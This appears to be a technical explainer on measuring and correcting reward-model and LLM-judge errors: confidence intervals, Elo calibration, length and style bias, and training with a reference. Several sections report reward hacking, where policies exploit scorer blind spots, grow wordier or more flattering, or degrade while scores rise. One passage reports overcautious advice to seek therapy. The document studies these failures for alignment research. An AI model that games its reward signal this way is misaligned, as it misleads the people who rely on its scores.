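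Bootstrapping gives an interval for any of the three statistics. Researchers draw n prompts at random, with replacement, from the n they have, keep all the responses to each prompt together, and recompute the statistic. They repeat this a few thousand times and report the range of the middle 95% of the results. With 1,000 prompts and a hard win rate of 55%, the interval runs from about 52% to 58%. If both candidates were scored against a shared reference, researchers should recompute the gap between them in each resample, because separate intervals don't account for the shared prompts and reference responses.

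The bootstrap works poorly when the result depends on rare prompts. In the example with ten prompts, about 35% of the resamples leave out the prompt with the difference of −9, and their mean difference is +0.5. The very wide interval is at least a warning. But if one prompt in ten causes this kind of failure, about 35% of the original ten-prompt samples won't include any such prompt, and resampling them can't reveal the problem.

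None of these methods captures the scorer's bias. If a reward model adds 0.3 to every response with bullet points, it does so in every resample, and more prompts only narrow the interval around the wrong value. In an example from Kargi and Salinas (2026), *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Gemini 2.5 had a win rate of 79.0% ± 2% on the Arena-Hard leaderboard with one language model as the judge and 49.1% ± 2.5% with another. The intervals don't overlap because they only cover chance in the choice of prompts, and not the difference between judges. Reward models can have a similar bias. When Eisenstein and colleagues used one to select responses, it scored its selections higher than other reward models did.

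### Elo ratings with calibrated score differences

To account for the scorer's bias, researchers need human judgements of at least some policies. Kargi and Salinas used them to estimate how people would rank a new model. They had people's votes for 55 models from Chatbot Arena, and they used eight open-weight language models as judges. Each judge compared about 25,000 pairs of responses, grading both responses from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity. The score difference was the average difference in grades. They ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

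The usual method reduces each comparison to a win, tie or loss, then fits a Bradley-Terry model that gives each language model a strength, which can be converted to an Elo rating. To test it, Kargi and Salinas held out each language model in turn, estimated its rating from the judge's verdicts, and compared that with its rating from people's votes. The average error was between 27.5 and 63.4 Elo points, depending on the judge. The estimated order of the models was much more accurate, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.98. The estimated ratings were too spread out, with strong models rated too high and weak ones too low.

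Suppose people prefer model A's response to model B's 60% of the time on every prompt, a gap of 70 Elo points. A judge that always picks the response most people prefer gives A a win rate of 100%, so the estimated gap is infinite. The judges in the study were far less consistent, but their verdicts still didn't distinguish narrow wins from decisive ones. The median score difference was about 0.61 when both models were in the top quarter, compared with 1.54 when one was in the top quarter and the other in the bottom quarter.

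Kargi and Salinas therefore replaced each win or loss with a probability, σ(β × score difference), and kept the rest of the procedure. They fitted β, an inverse temperature, to people's choices between the other 54 models, excluding ties. The fitted values were between 0.36 and 0.60, so probabilities computed from the unscaled differences would have been overconfident.

| Judge | Average error with wins and losses | Average error with calibrated probabilities |
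| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.4 | 17.1 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 55.9 | 15.7 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 48.2 | 21.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.4 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.0 | 13.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.9 | 24.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 34.5 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.5 | 16.7 |
| Mean | 45.9 | 17.9 |

The order of the models hardly changed, so almost all of the improvement was in the spacing between them.

It's less clear that the size of each score difference helped. In a follow-up test, Kargi and Salinas gave every win the same probability, whatever the score difference. With a probability of 0.75, the average error was 17.5, slightly better than the 17.8 for calibrated differences in the same test. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from not treating wins as certain. But they chose 0.75 by checking afterwards which value worked best, and a poor choice raised the error a lot, to 35.4 at 0.95 and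 40.9 at 0.55. Fitting β to human choices finds about how far to lower the win probabilities without knowing the answer in advance.

To put an interval around each rating, they used conformal prediction, which bases the width on how wrong the method has been before. They took 27 models with known human ratings and divided each model's error by its bootstrap standard error. The 26th smallest of these 27 ratios is the multiplier q. For a new model,

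interval = estimated rating ± q × bootstrap standard error

If a new model has an estimated rating of 1,250 with a standard error of 10, and q is 3.8, the interval runs from 1,212 to 1,288. Because q comes from the gap between the judge's ratings and people's, the interval allows for the judge's bias as well as chance. It will contain the human rating at least 90% of the time on average if the new model is like the 27 used to find q. On the other 28 models, the intervals contained the human rating in 92 to 96% of cases. Their median width was 74 to 143 points, compared with 132 to 261 with plain wins and losses. Even 74 points is often much wider than the gaps between models near the top of a leaderboard.

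The condition that new models resemble the old ones matters in practice. When Kargi and Salinas reused the same q, the intervals contained the human rating only 71% of the time on newer Chatbot Arena data and 82% on a French dataset. Recomputing q with human ratings from the new data raised both figures to about 94%. On the French data, calibration also made the two Qwen judges' rankings worse. Their score differences there only weakly predicted which response people preferred, and Qwen3-32B changed its choice in 47% of comparisons when the responses swapped places.

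Kargi and Salinas tested language-model judges, not reward models. Their method needs only a score difference and some human choices, so it should work with a reward model too, but the size of the improvement could be quite different. *Who can we trust?* (2026) compares several other ways to combine the judgements, including averaging each response's win probabilities without fitting a Bradley-Terry model. Whichever method they use, researchers should jointly fit all the ratings they want to compare. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) points out that ratings from separate tournaments can't be subtracted from one another, because each tournament has its own zero. Two judges can also give equal ratings and still have different preferences.

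### The win rate of best-of-N selection

A reward model's own scores can't show whether best-of-N selection with that reward model helps. Suppose the reference is one ordinary response from the same policy. The N candidates and the reference are then N + 1 independent draws, and the reference has the highest score with probability 1 / (N + 1). Without ties, the hard win rate is therefore

N / (N + 1)

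For N = 16, this is 94%, even if the reward model assigns scores at random.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, show how to estimate the rate at which people would prefer the selected response. Their method starts from existing comparisons, in which the policy wrote two independent responses, a and b, to each prompt and a person chose between them. Most of these responses wouldn't have survived best-of-N selection, so the method gives more weight to comparisons where a would have been a likely winner. If F is the share of the policy's responses that score below a, the weight is

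w = N × F^(N−1)

Response a is chosen if the other N − 1 responses all score lower, which has probability F^(N−1). It could be any of the N draws, so its weight is N·F^(N−1). For N = 4, the weight is 0.5 for a median response, 2.9 for one at the 90th percentile and almost 4 for the best. Estimating F requires only more samples and their scores, so the method works with models available only through an online service that doesn't provide the probabilities of whole responses.

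Let Y be 1 if the person preferred a and 0 otherwise. The average of w × Y estimates the win rate, but it is noisy for large N because a few comparisons have nearly all the weight. To reduce the noise, Schweisthal and colleagues start from a predicted win rate and use the human choices to correct it:

win rate = average of [m(x) + w × (Y − p(x, a, b))]

Here p is a predicted probability that a person prefers a to b, such as the sigmoid of the score difference, and m is the average of p when best-of-N selection picks a and b is an ordinary response. If p is 0.1 too high everywhere, m is also 0.1 too high, but the correction averages −0.1 because the weights average 1, so the errors cancel. The estimate therefore doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model being true, and it works even if people prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a.

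This version for preferences is a mathematical extension that the paper doesn't test. Its experiments estimate average reward, using simulated data and the accuracy of answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In a simulation with N = 8, intervals based on predictions alone were 0.003 wide and never contained the true value. The corrected intervals were 0.052 wide and contained it 94.7% of the time, close to the intended 95%.

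The correction was less reliable for large N. On GSM8K with N = 256, the intervals contained the true value in only 75 to 90% of repetitions, depending on the models. The weights were so uneven that 3,973 prompts carried about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones. The same limit would apply to human preferences, since the weights depend only on N and the ranks of the responses.

The method can also help developers choose N. For each N, Schweisthal and colleagues estimate the improvement over N = 1 on the same prompts and compute a lower confidence bound that accounts for testing several values of N. They choose N > 1 only if a bound is above zero. In one test with the language model Qwen3.5-4B and a weak reward model, N = 1 was the best choice. Picking the N with the highest estimate reduced accuracy in 73% of repetitions, and using the lower bounds cut this to 14%.

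## When does a higher score not mean a better answer?

A reward model can score the worse of two answers higher. Subtracting the reference's score removes errors that add the same amount to both scores, but not errors linked to something on which the answers differ, such as length, formatting or tone.

### Which errors cancel

Suppose the raw score is the sum of three parts:

r(x, y) = quality(x, y) + C(x) + b(f(y))

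Here C(x) is the prompt offset, f(y) is some feature of the response, such as its length, and b is the bonus that the reward model gives for that feature beyond what it adds to quality. The difference between a candidate and a reference is then

quality(candidate) − quality(reference) + b(f(candidate)) − b(f(reference))

The prompt offset cancels in the score difference, and so does any length bonus if both answers have the same length. But suppose the reward model adds 0.5 for every 100 words, and the candidate has 300 words and the reference 100. Length alone then raises the candidate's score by 1 relative to the reference's, so even if the answers are equally good, the implied preference probability is 0.73. If the candidate's policy always writes longer answers than the reference, averaging over more prompts won't remove this error.

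*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that a scoring error does damage when it favours behaviour that selection or training can increase. Adding the same constant to every score does no damage.

A reference in the candidate's own style therefore cancels more bias than one in a different style. In the summarisation work, the author's summary of the post about the 22-year-old begins "long relationship; fell in love with an other person". A language model's full sentences differ from this in both style and content, so the score difference reflects both.

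Even a change that both answers share may not cancel out of the score difference, because a neural network doesn't compute a score by adding up separate parts. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 reward models on chat questions from RM-Bench. One test added a random, meaningless username to the end of each prompt. If this had changed only the prompt offset, every score difference would have stayed the same, but in 12 of the 26 models the average implied probability for the better response fell by a statistically significant amount.

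### Length

Length is the most studied bias. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer responses are over-represented among the chosen responses in preference datasets, so reward models can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Some of the increase in score is justified, since a longer answer can contain more useful information. The bias is the part of the increase that the extra information doesn't justify.

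Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the length bonus from scores that the reward model has already produced, without retraining it. (Their "calibration" means removing a bias, not matching probabilities to people's choices.) They take a large set of scored responses and work out the average score m(L) of responses with about L characters. They then correct each score difference d:

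corrected difference = d − [m(length of candidate) − m(length of reference)]

Suppose responses of about 1,500 characters score 2.0 on average and responses of about 500 characters score 1.2. If a 1,500-character candidate outscores a 500-character reference by 1.1, subtracting the 0.8 average difference between those lengths leaves a lead of only 0.3, and the implied preference probability falls from 0.75 to 0.57.

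The simplest way to compute m(L) is to average the scores of all responses within a fixed distance of L. Too small a distance leaves too few responses to average, and too large a distance smooths out real changes in the bonus. Huang, Qiu and colleagues get better results from locally weighted regression, which fits a straight line around each length and gives nearby responses more weight.

The method assumes that longer answers are no better on average than shorter ones, so it treats any average rise in score with length as bias. Where longer answers really are better, the correction removes a real quality difference from the scores. If responses to different prompts are pooled, and the prompts that call for long answers happen to have high prompt offsets, m(L) will also rise with length even if the reward model has no length bias. The correction will then wrongly penalise the longer of two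 answers to the same prompt.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues corrected 33 reward models for length bias and tested them on RewardBench. The best version of the correction, which subtracts 0.001 per character from the reward and then applies the regression, raised the benchmark score by 3.11 points on average. It made four models worse, by about one point at most. The average strength of the rank correlation between length and reward fell from 0.29 to 0.02. These gains depend on the benchmark, because the same correction would lower accuracy on pairs where the better answer is usually the longer one.

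A simpler, common alternative to the regression is to subtract a fixed amount per character, but this works unevenly because reward models score on different scales. A penalty of 1 for every 1,000 characters is large when a model's scores differ by 1 or 2, but trivial when they differ by 20. To test how easily a policy could raise its win rate by changing its length, Huang, Qiu and colleagues prompted five language models to answer normally, in as much detail as possible, and as concisely as possible. For a reward model called Eurus-RM-7b, their measure of how much the win rates varied was 37.8% with the fixed penalty and 11.8% with the regression.

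Correcting for length can also make the length bias worse on new data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested a correction that removes a direction linked to length from the reward model's internal representation. On RewardBench 2, which differed from the data used to find the direction, the correction raised one model's rank correlation between length and score from 0.37 to 0.44. Anyone who uses such a correction should measure the correlation again on the responses they want to compare.

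### Style and other biases

Reward models also respond to many features besides length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures paragraph breaks, overlapping words, exclamation marks and bold text. *Reward Bias Substitution* adds confident wording, agreement with the user, redundant whitespace and invented supporting details, and reports that the best current reward models have all of these biases.

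A reward model can score a worse answer higher because of its style. According to *SteerRM* (2026), many reward models do little better than guessing on the hard part of RM-Bench, which controls for style. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) collected pairs from Chatbot Arena in which style conflicts with people's choice. On average, five reward models agreed with people on only 32.8% of these pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that the models tend to follow style when it conflicts with human preference, but 32.8% isn't their accuracy on ordinary pairs, since the test contains only such conflicts.

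Liu and colleagues correct the bias by changing only the weights w in the final linear layer. For each feature, they estimate the direction v in the hidden state that varies with it, and remove some of the part of w that points along v:

w′ = w − λ × (w · v / v · v) × v

With λ = 1, moving the hidden state along v no longer changes the score. They choose λ separately for each feature and limit how much accuracy the reward model may lose on ordinary preference pairs. For each new dataset, they apply the edits for the features that affect its scores most, which requires no preference labels. Average accuracy on the style-conflict pairs rose to 50.8%, so the edits removed most of the systematic error but didn't make the models good at judging these pairs.

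The bias also affected policies trained on the scores. Liu and colleagues trained two language models and used a third, Claude Sonnet 5, to judge their answers. When they trained Qwen3-4B with the original version of one reward model, its average answer grew from 274 to 331 words, while its quality rose only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10. With the edited reward model, answers averaged 285 words and quality rose to 4.53. Llama-3.2-3B gained about the same quality with either version, but its answers were less wordy and less flattering with the edited one.

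Correcting one bias doesn't correct the others and may make them matter more. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that removing the length bonus alone shifts optimisation towards other features the reward model favours, most likely agreement with the user and confident wording. Tests by Zang and colleagues also suggest that resistance to one bias doesn't reliably predict resistance to another. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM was one of only two models without a severe length bias among the ten that Huang, Qiu and colleagues examined. In *Reward Auditor*, longer responses didn't reduce this model's confidence in the better answer, but translating the responses into another language reduced it more than for any of the other 25 models.

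Across all 26 models, restyling the responses generally did more harm than adding noise to the prompts. Translation significantly reduced the confidence of all but four models. Zang and colleagues counted 21 models that failed one or both kinds of test.

To see whether this affects training, they trained two policies with each of the five least and five most vulnerable reward models, one policy on clean data and the other on data with noisy prompts and varied response styles. The more vulnerable the reward model, the less often GPT-5 preferred the policy trained on the altered data (a rank correlation of −0.88). The correlation is based on only ten reward models, all from the extremes, so it probably overstates how well the test would predict results for a typical one.

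### Scores that favour particular policies

A policy's style can earn it higher scores on almost every prompt. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for such policies with five reward models, averaging each model's scores for a policy over the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval. Every policy answered the same prompts, so the prompt offsets didn't affect the ranking. Each reward model's averages correlated strongly with the policies' Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena.

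But some policies scored much higher than their Elo ratings would suggest. The clearest case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, which had an Elo rating of 1216, compared with 1272 for GPT-4o mini. Some reward models still scored it above policies that people clearly preferred. The overrated policies had all been trained with preference optimisation, the family of methods that includes DPO. Zhu, Tan and colleagues suspect the cause is shared training methods or datasets. A policy trained on the same kind of preference data as the reward model could easily have learned the same biases.

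To measure the problem, they compare two win rates. The Elo ratings of 1216 and 1272 imply that people prefer the SimPO model's response 42% of the time. Call this P, and let P̂ be the soft win rate from the reward model's scores. The mismatch degree is

mismatch = |P̂ − P| / max(P, 1 − P)

The denominator is the largest possible gap for a given P, so the mismatch always lies between 0 and 1. Skywork-RM has the highest mismatch of the reward models, at 0.639. This corresponds to a gap of 37 percentage points, since its scores imply that the SimPO model wins about 79% of the time rather than 42%.

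To correct the bias, they add one number Δ to all the overrated policy's scores, choosing it so that

average of σ(score of overrated policy + Δ − score of reference policy) = P

In practice, Zhu, Tan and colleagues minimise the squared difference between the two sides. If the SimPO model led by 1.33 on every prompt, which implies a 79% win rate, Δ would have to be −1.65 to bring the win rate down to 42%. They had both policies answer 20,000 prompts, added Δ, labelled the higher-scoring response as better, and trained the reward model further on these labels. Because this builds the correction into the reward model, users don't need to know which policy wrote a response.

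The table shows the mismatch before correction and the accuracy on RM-Bench before and after it. In the hard pairs, the worse response has the more elaborate style.

| Reward model | Mismatch | Gap in win rate (points) | Average accuracy | Chat | Hard pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-RM | 0.639 | 37 | 69.9 → 71.5 | 68.7 → 73.9 | 47.5 → 49.3 |
| FsfairX-RM | 0.554 | 32 | 67.7 → 68.5 | 62.5 → 64.5 | 44.9 → 45.4 |
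| Mistral-RM | 0.528 | 31 | 64.7 → 65.2 | 60.8 → 63.2 | 37.5 → 36.3 |
| GRM-RM | 0.508 | 29 | 67.9 → 69.0 | 63.6 → 66.2 | 49.6 → 48.3 |
| BTRM-RM | 0.162 | 9 | 66.3 → 66.0 | 60.0 → 60.2 | 37.1 → 34.8 |

The average gain was 0.74 points. Skywork-RM, which had the largest mismatch, gained the most, and BTRM-RM, which had the smallest, got slightly worse. Further training on the same responses without the offset generally changed little, although it raised Mistral-RM's average by 0.5 points, the same as with the offset. Zhu, Tan and colleagues conclude that the correction makes reward models less dependent on style. That may be true of Skywork-RM, but accuracy on the hard pairs, which test this most directly, fell for three of the five models.

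The correction reduced the mismatch it targets, from 0.639 to 0.03 for Skywork-RM on the two policies. Training Skywork-RM on 55,000 real Chatbot Arena comparisons reduced the mismatch only to 0.459 and lowered the model's average accuracy from 69.9% to 60.4%. However, a single offset per policy is crude because the mismatch varies with the kind of prompt. Zhu, Tan and colleagues measured it separately for six kinds and found that it ranged from 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 for factual questions. Using a separate offset for each kind raised the average accuracy by another 0.9 points.

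The method treats Elo ratings as the truth. The exact ratings matter little. When newer ratings raised the reference policy by 43 points and the SimPO model by 62, the corrected reward model's accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. The choice of prompts matters more. Chatbot Arena voters write their own prompts, so an Elo rating describes performance on those, and the SimPO model could be better on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts than on the voters' prompts. Zhu, Tan and colleagues reply that AlpacaEval rankings have a 98% correlation with Chatbot Arena's. But a correlation that high still allows a few exceptions, and the SimPO model is one of them, with a higher AlpacaEval win rate than GPT-4o.

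*Reward Bias Substitution* cites an analysis that found length to be a dominant style factor in people's votes, so matching a reward model to Elo ratings can preserve a length bias that the voters share. The mismatch also reflects the scale of the reward model's scores as well as any bias. If people prefer one policy 60% of the time on every prompt and the reward model's score differences are three times too large, the soft win rate will be 77%, even though the model isn't biased towards either policy. Fitting a temperature first would separate the effects of scale and bias.

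### Policies optimised against the scorer

Training and selection make these errors worse because they favour responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose the quality of a policy's responses follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error of the same size. The highest-scoring of 16 responses will score 2.5 above average, with 1.25 coming from quality and 1.25 from error. The reference response wasn't selected for its score, so its error is zero on average, and subtracting its score does not remove the selected response's error.

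In this example, quality still rises with N, but more slowly than the score. Over-optimisation, where quality stalls or falls, requires errors that become larger or more common as the policy moves away from ordinary responses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that an imperfect reward model doesn't always lead to this. Depending on its errors, quality under best-of-N selection can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

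Anthropic's researchers tested for over-optimisation in 2022. They split their human comparisons into two halves and trained separate reward models on each half. They then trained policies with the "train" reward models and scored the responses with both the "train" and "test" models. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the test models scored the policies lower than the train models did. Larger reward models were more robust to over-optimisation than smaller ones.

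The researchers warned that both models might share errors, which this comparison can't reveal. Crowdworkers' choices, which are more direct evidence, showed that the policies improved but that their Elo scores didn't match the reward models' predictions. Earlier policies had also shown recognisable over-optimisation, giving the same exaggerated answers to any remotely sensitive question, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed mild displeasure.

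*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment that replaced human annotators with a fixed "gold" reward model, which made it possible to measure the decline exactly. Researchers optimised policies against other reward models and tracked the gold score as each policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew. The gold score first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of that divergence, then fell.

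In the same year, Eisenstein and colleagues showed that their 25 reward models, which were almost equally accurate on familiar data, disagreed about optimised responses. When one of them picked the best of several responses, the others scored its picks lower, especially those built on a different pretrained model. Larger reward models didn't close this gap. During reinforcement learning, the reward models also agreed less and less on how to rank the policy's responses, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Their agreement on the original data therefore didn't predict whether they would agree about the trained policy.

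The open reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation work, from 2024, includes a more extreme failure. Two training runs of the 1-billion-parameter model moved unusually far from the SFT model, with KL divergences of around 50 and 85. Both received a higher training reward than the other runs. But a GPT model acting as judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy. The over-optimised summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces.

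The same pattern appears with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy on medical questions, rewarding answers that met a list of written criteria. On a different set of medical questions, the scores from the training scorer and a separate gold scorer rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31%. The training scorer's score then climbed to 72% while the gold score fell, and by step 600 the policy was worse than it had been at step 240.

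*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) is the most detailed recent study of this question. It trains policies using generative reward models, which read two short stories and pick the better one. The gold judge is a 32-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of Reddit stories to predict which got more votes. It agrees with the votes on 79% of new pairs. The smaller judges used to train the policies have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and were trained on the gold judge's choices.

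Some of these judges reason in writing before they answer, and others answer directly. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the direct-answer judges reached a higher peak score from the gold judge. Accuracy was also a poor guide when comparing versions of the same judge from different points in its training. A reasoning judge that agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of pairs produced a better policy than a later version that agreed on 82.3%.

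In one run, the policy's Elo rating under the reasoning judge used to train it rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating under the gold judge, on a separate scale, fell from 803 to 501. At step 460, a policy trained with an ordinary language model not trained as a judge had a higher gold rating, 542. Policies trained with larger judges were generally better, even when the judge was already larger than the policy, so improving the scorer still helps.

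### How independent is a second scorer?

A second scorer can detect only the errors that it doesn't share with the first. In the example with 16 responses, the selected response's quality was 1.25 above average, and the first scorer overrated it by another 1.25. If the second scorer's errors are the same size as the first's and correlate with them at ρ, it will overrate the selected response by 1.25ρ.

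| Correlation between errors | Gain according to first scorer | Gain according to second scorer | Gap between scorers | True gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0 | 1.25 |

A small gap between two scorers can mean that the first has little error or that both have the same error. A large gap is easier to interpret because at least one of them must be wrong.

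Anthropic trained a second scorer on a held-out half of the comparisons, so its labels differ from the first scorer's. But both scorers start from the same pretrained base and use labels from the same kind of annotators. The second scorer can reveal errors that come from memorising particular labels, but it will usually miss a preference for long answers, because that preference is in both halves of the data.

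Reward models in an ensemble share less error when each has a different pretrained base. Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles of five reward models to select the best of several summaries. According to a larger reward model, the selected summaries beat the SFT model's 90% of the time when the five had different pretraining seeds, compared with 87.3% when they shared a pretrained base and 85.3% with a single reward model. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that combining the scores conservatively can also substantially reduce over-optimisation, particularly when the training labels are noisy.

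Reward models with different bases can still learn the same biases from shared preference data. In the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, training for helpfulness with an ensemble raised the share of answers written as lists to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Training for better summaries doubled their length, and training for factual accuracy produced shorter summaries with fewer numbers. All five members of each ensemble favoured these changes, so checking for disagreement among them would not have revealed the problem. Ensembles are best at flagging responses similar to training examples with unclear labels. On responses far from the training data, all the members may make the same mistake.

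The evaluator's training data matters for the same reason. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and also with PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't been trained on that data. Evaluating with PaLM 2 revealed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the policy worse. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) points out that a policy with the same pretrained base as its reward model might find the reward model's blind spots more easily, although the earlier studies it cites don't test this directly. Developers who can choose should therefore use a scorer whose preference data and base both differ from the reward model's, and preferably one whose base also differs from the policy's.

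The October 2026 study shows how much a result can depend on the evaluator. No people judged the stories. The gold judge and training judges are all Qwen3 models, and the training judges learned from the gold judge's labels. In two of the eight comparisons, a different, much larger Qwen3 model also compared the best policies from direct-answer and reasoning judges. The gold judge's Elo gaps of 135 and 269 points imply that the direct-answer side should win about 69% and 82% of the time. The second judge preferred that side in 17 of 40 cases and 25 of 40, or 52.5% overall, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%. This gives the gold judge's gaps little support but doesn't refute them, because the gaps are themselves uncertain.

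A scorer that evaluates only one prompt at a time can't detect some failures. In one of those runs, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated point began with the same line. Each story might deserve its high rating when read alone, but a user who asked for ten would notice the repetition. To find such failures, developers have to compare responses across prompts, for example by measuring how often openings repeat, how often lists appear and how long responses are on average, and tracking how these change during training. These measurements take little compute and don't depend on any reward model.

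Human judgements of the current policy's responses are the best check on errors that all the automatic scorers share, and a small sample can be enough. If a reward model implies an 80% win rate and people prefer the policy in 110 of 200 comparisons, the 95% interval for the human win rate is 48% to 62%, far below the prediction. Some of the pairs should be chosen at random, because pairs on which the scorers disagree can't reveal the errors they share. People who judge quickly may also favour length and confident wording, as a reward model does. For factual questions, annotators need enough time and information to check the answers.

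The checks also have to continue, because a policy trained on a corrected reward model will produce new kinds of responses. Anthropic's team repeatedly collected comparisons of its latest policies' responses, added them to the data and retrained both the reward model and the policy. To separate the effect of newer data from that of more data, the team compared two policies whose reward models were trained on datasets of equal size. One dataset came only from early models, and the other was an even mix that included responses from newer policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mix.

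## How is the comparison with a reference used in training?

Developers can subtract a reference response's score from every reward during reinforcement learning, but subtraction alone doesn't change which policy is best. It shifts the rewards of all responses to a prompt by the same amount, so it changes only the prompt offset, which cancels out of the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. A reference changes the training goal only if developers apply a non-linear function, such as the sigmoid, to the score difference.

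### What subtraction does change

Subtraction can still affect how training reaches its goal. Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, sample responses and adjust the probability of each one in proportion to its reward. If every response to a prompt scores around 10, a below-average response still becomes more likely when it is sampled, and this error averages out only over many samples. Subtracting a typical score, called a baseline, makes a below-average response less likely as soon as it is sampled.

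The usual explanation for why a baseline helps is that it makes the updates less noisy, but Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Beyond variance reduction* that noise doesn't fully explain how learning proceeds. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that, for one algorithm, the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without a baseline. The baseline helps that algorithm by making its updates less aggressive.

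A baseline can also change the result if the algorithm learns from responses generated by another policy, such as an older version of the policy being trained. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes a method in which adding a negative constant to the rewards discourages the policy from making a response much more likely than it was when sampled. Subtracting a positive reference score would therefore act like a mild extra KL penalty.

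Experiments with language models disagree about whether subtraction helps. Wang and colleagues found that it made no difference. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* reports that subtracting the average score of several SFT responses produced a policy that beat ordinary PPO on four test sets, by 6 to 28 percentage points more wins than losses. (GPT-4 judged the pairs, and people decided those where it saw a tie or contradicted itself.)

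The paper's explanation is that subtraction reduces the influence of prompts on which the reward model is noisy, because the average score difference is smaller there. But the updates depend on differences between responses to the same prompt, and subtracting a constant from their scores doesn't change those differences. A more likely cause is that the experiment also divided rewards by their running standard deviation, which shrinks when subtracting a steady reference score removes the offsets between prompts. With the same spreads as in the earlier whitening example, the divisor would fall from about 3.2 to about 1. Differences between responses would then be about three times as large relative to the KL penalty, which has the same effect as cutting β to about a third.

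Subtraction has no effect at all in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used alternative to PPO. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives each one the advantage

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* that adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves every advantage unchanged.

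### Rewarding the chance of beating the reference

Wang and colleagues derive a non-linear reward from what they want training to produce. They call a response good if a person would prefer it to the reference response, and they want the policy to write the good responses that the reference policy could have written. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each response should then be proportional to

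π_ref(y | x) × P(good | x, y)

You could sample from this distribution by having the reference policy write responses, asking a person to compare each with the reference response, and keeping only the winners. Wang and colleagues raise P(good | x, y) to the power 1/β to make the selection stricter or looser. With β = 1/3, for example, a response would have to win three independent comparisons to be kept.

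For any reward u, the best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(u(x, y) / β). This matches the target if exp(u) equals P(good | x, y). Under the Bradley-Terry model, that probability is the sigmoid of the score difference, so

u(x, y) = log P(good | x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, reference))

This is the log-sigmoid-centred reward. The table shows how much training raises the probability of the better of two responses relative to the other when β = 1.

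| Chance of beating the reference | Factor with raw scores | Factor with log-sigmoid-centred reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 and 0.1 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 and 0.999 | 10 | 1.01 |

In the last row, the raw scores differ by log(0.999 / 0.001) − log(0.99 / 0.01), or 2.31, so the factor is e^2.31, or about 10. With the transformed reward, the factor is 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.01. A smaller β widens the gap between the two factors, which become about 11 billion and 1.09 at β = 0.1.

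If the reference is already good, people would hardly care whether a response beats it with probability 0.99 or 0.999, and the reward model probably can't measure the difference reliably. With raw scores, going from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the reward slightly more than going from 0.5 to 0.9. The transformed reward focuses training on prompts where the policy still loses to the reference.

To test this, Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They used many values of β and compared policies at similar KL divergences from the SFT model. The transformed reward gave higher win rates at every divergence. For helpfulness, a response won only if their larger reward model scored it above the 85th percentile of SFT responses. That percentile was also the reference in training, so this test favoured the transformed reward. But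 the result was the same when a larger PaLM 2 model compared the responses with random SFT responses. Policies trained with the transformed reward also wrote fewer needless lists and told users less often to consult a professional.

### Where to set the reference

The log-sigmoid is almost a straight line well below the reference and almost flat well above it. Training with too high a reference therefore works much like training with raw scores, while too low a reference makes the reward nearly flat from the start and leaves the policy little to learn from. Wang and colleagues got worse results using zero as the reference score on every prompt than using raw scores. Because of the prompt offsets, zero can be too high on one prompt and too low on another.

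They therefore wanted a reference that is good but within the policy's reach, so they chose a stock refusal for harmlessness and the 85th percentile of SFT scores for helpfulness. The SFT model already exceeds that score about one time in seven.

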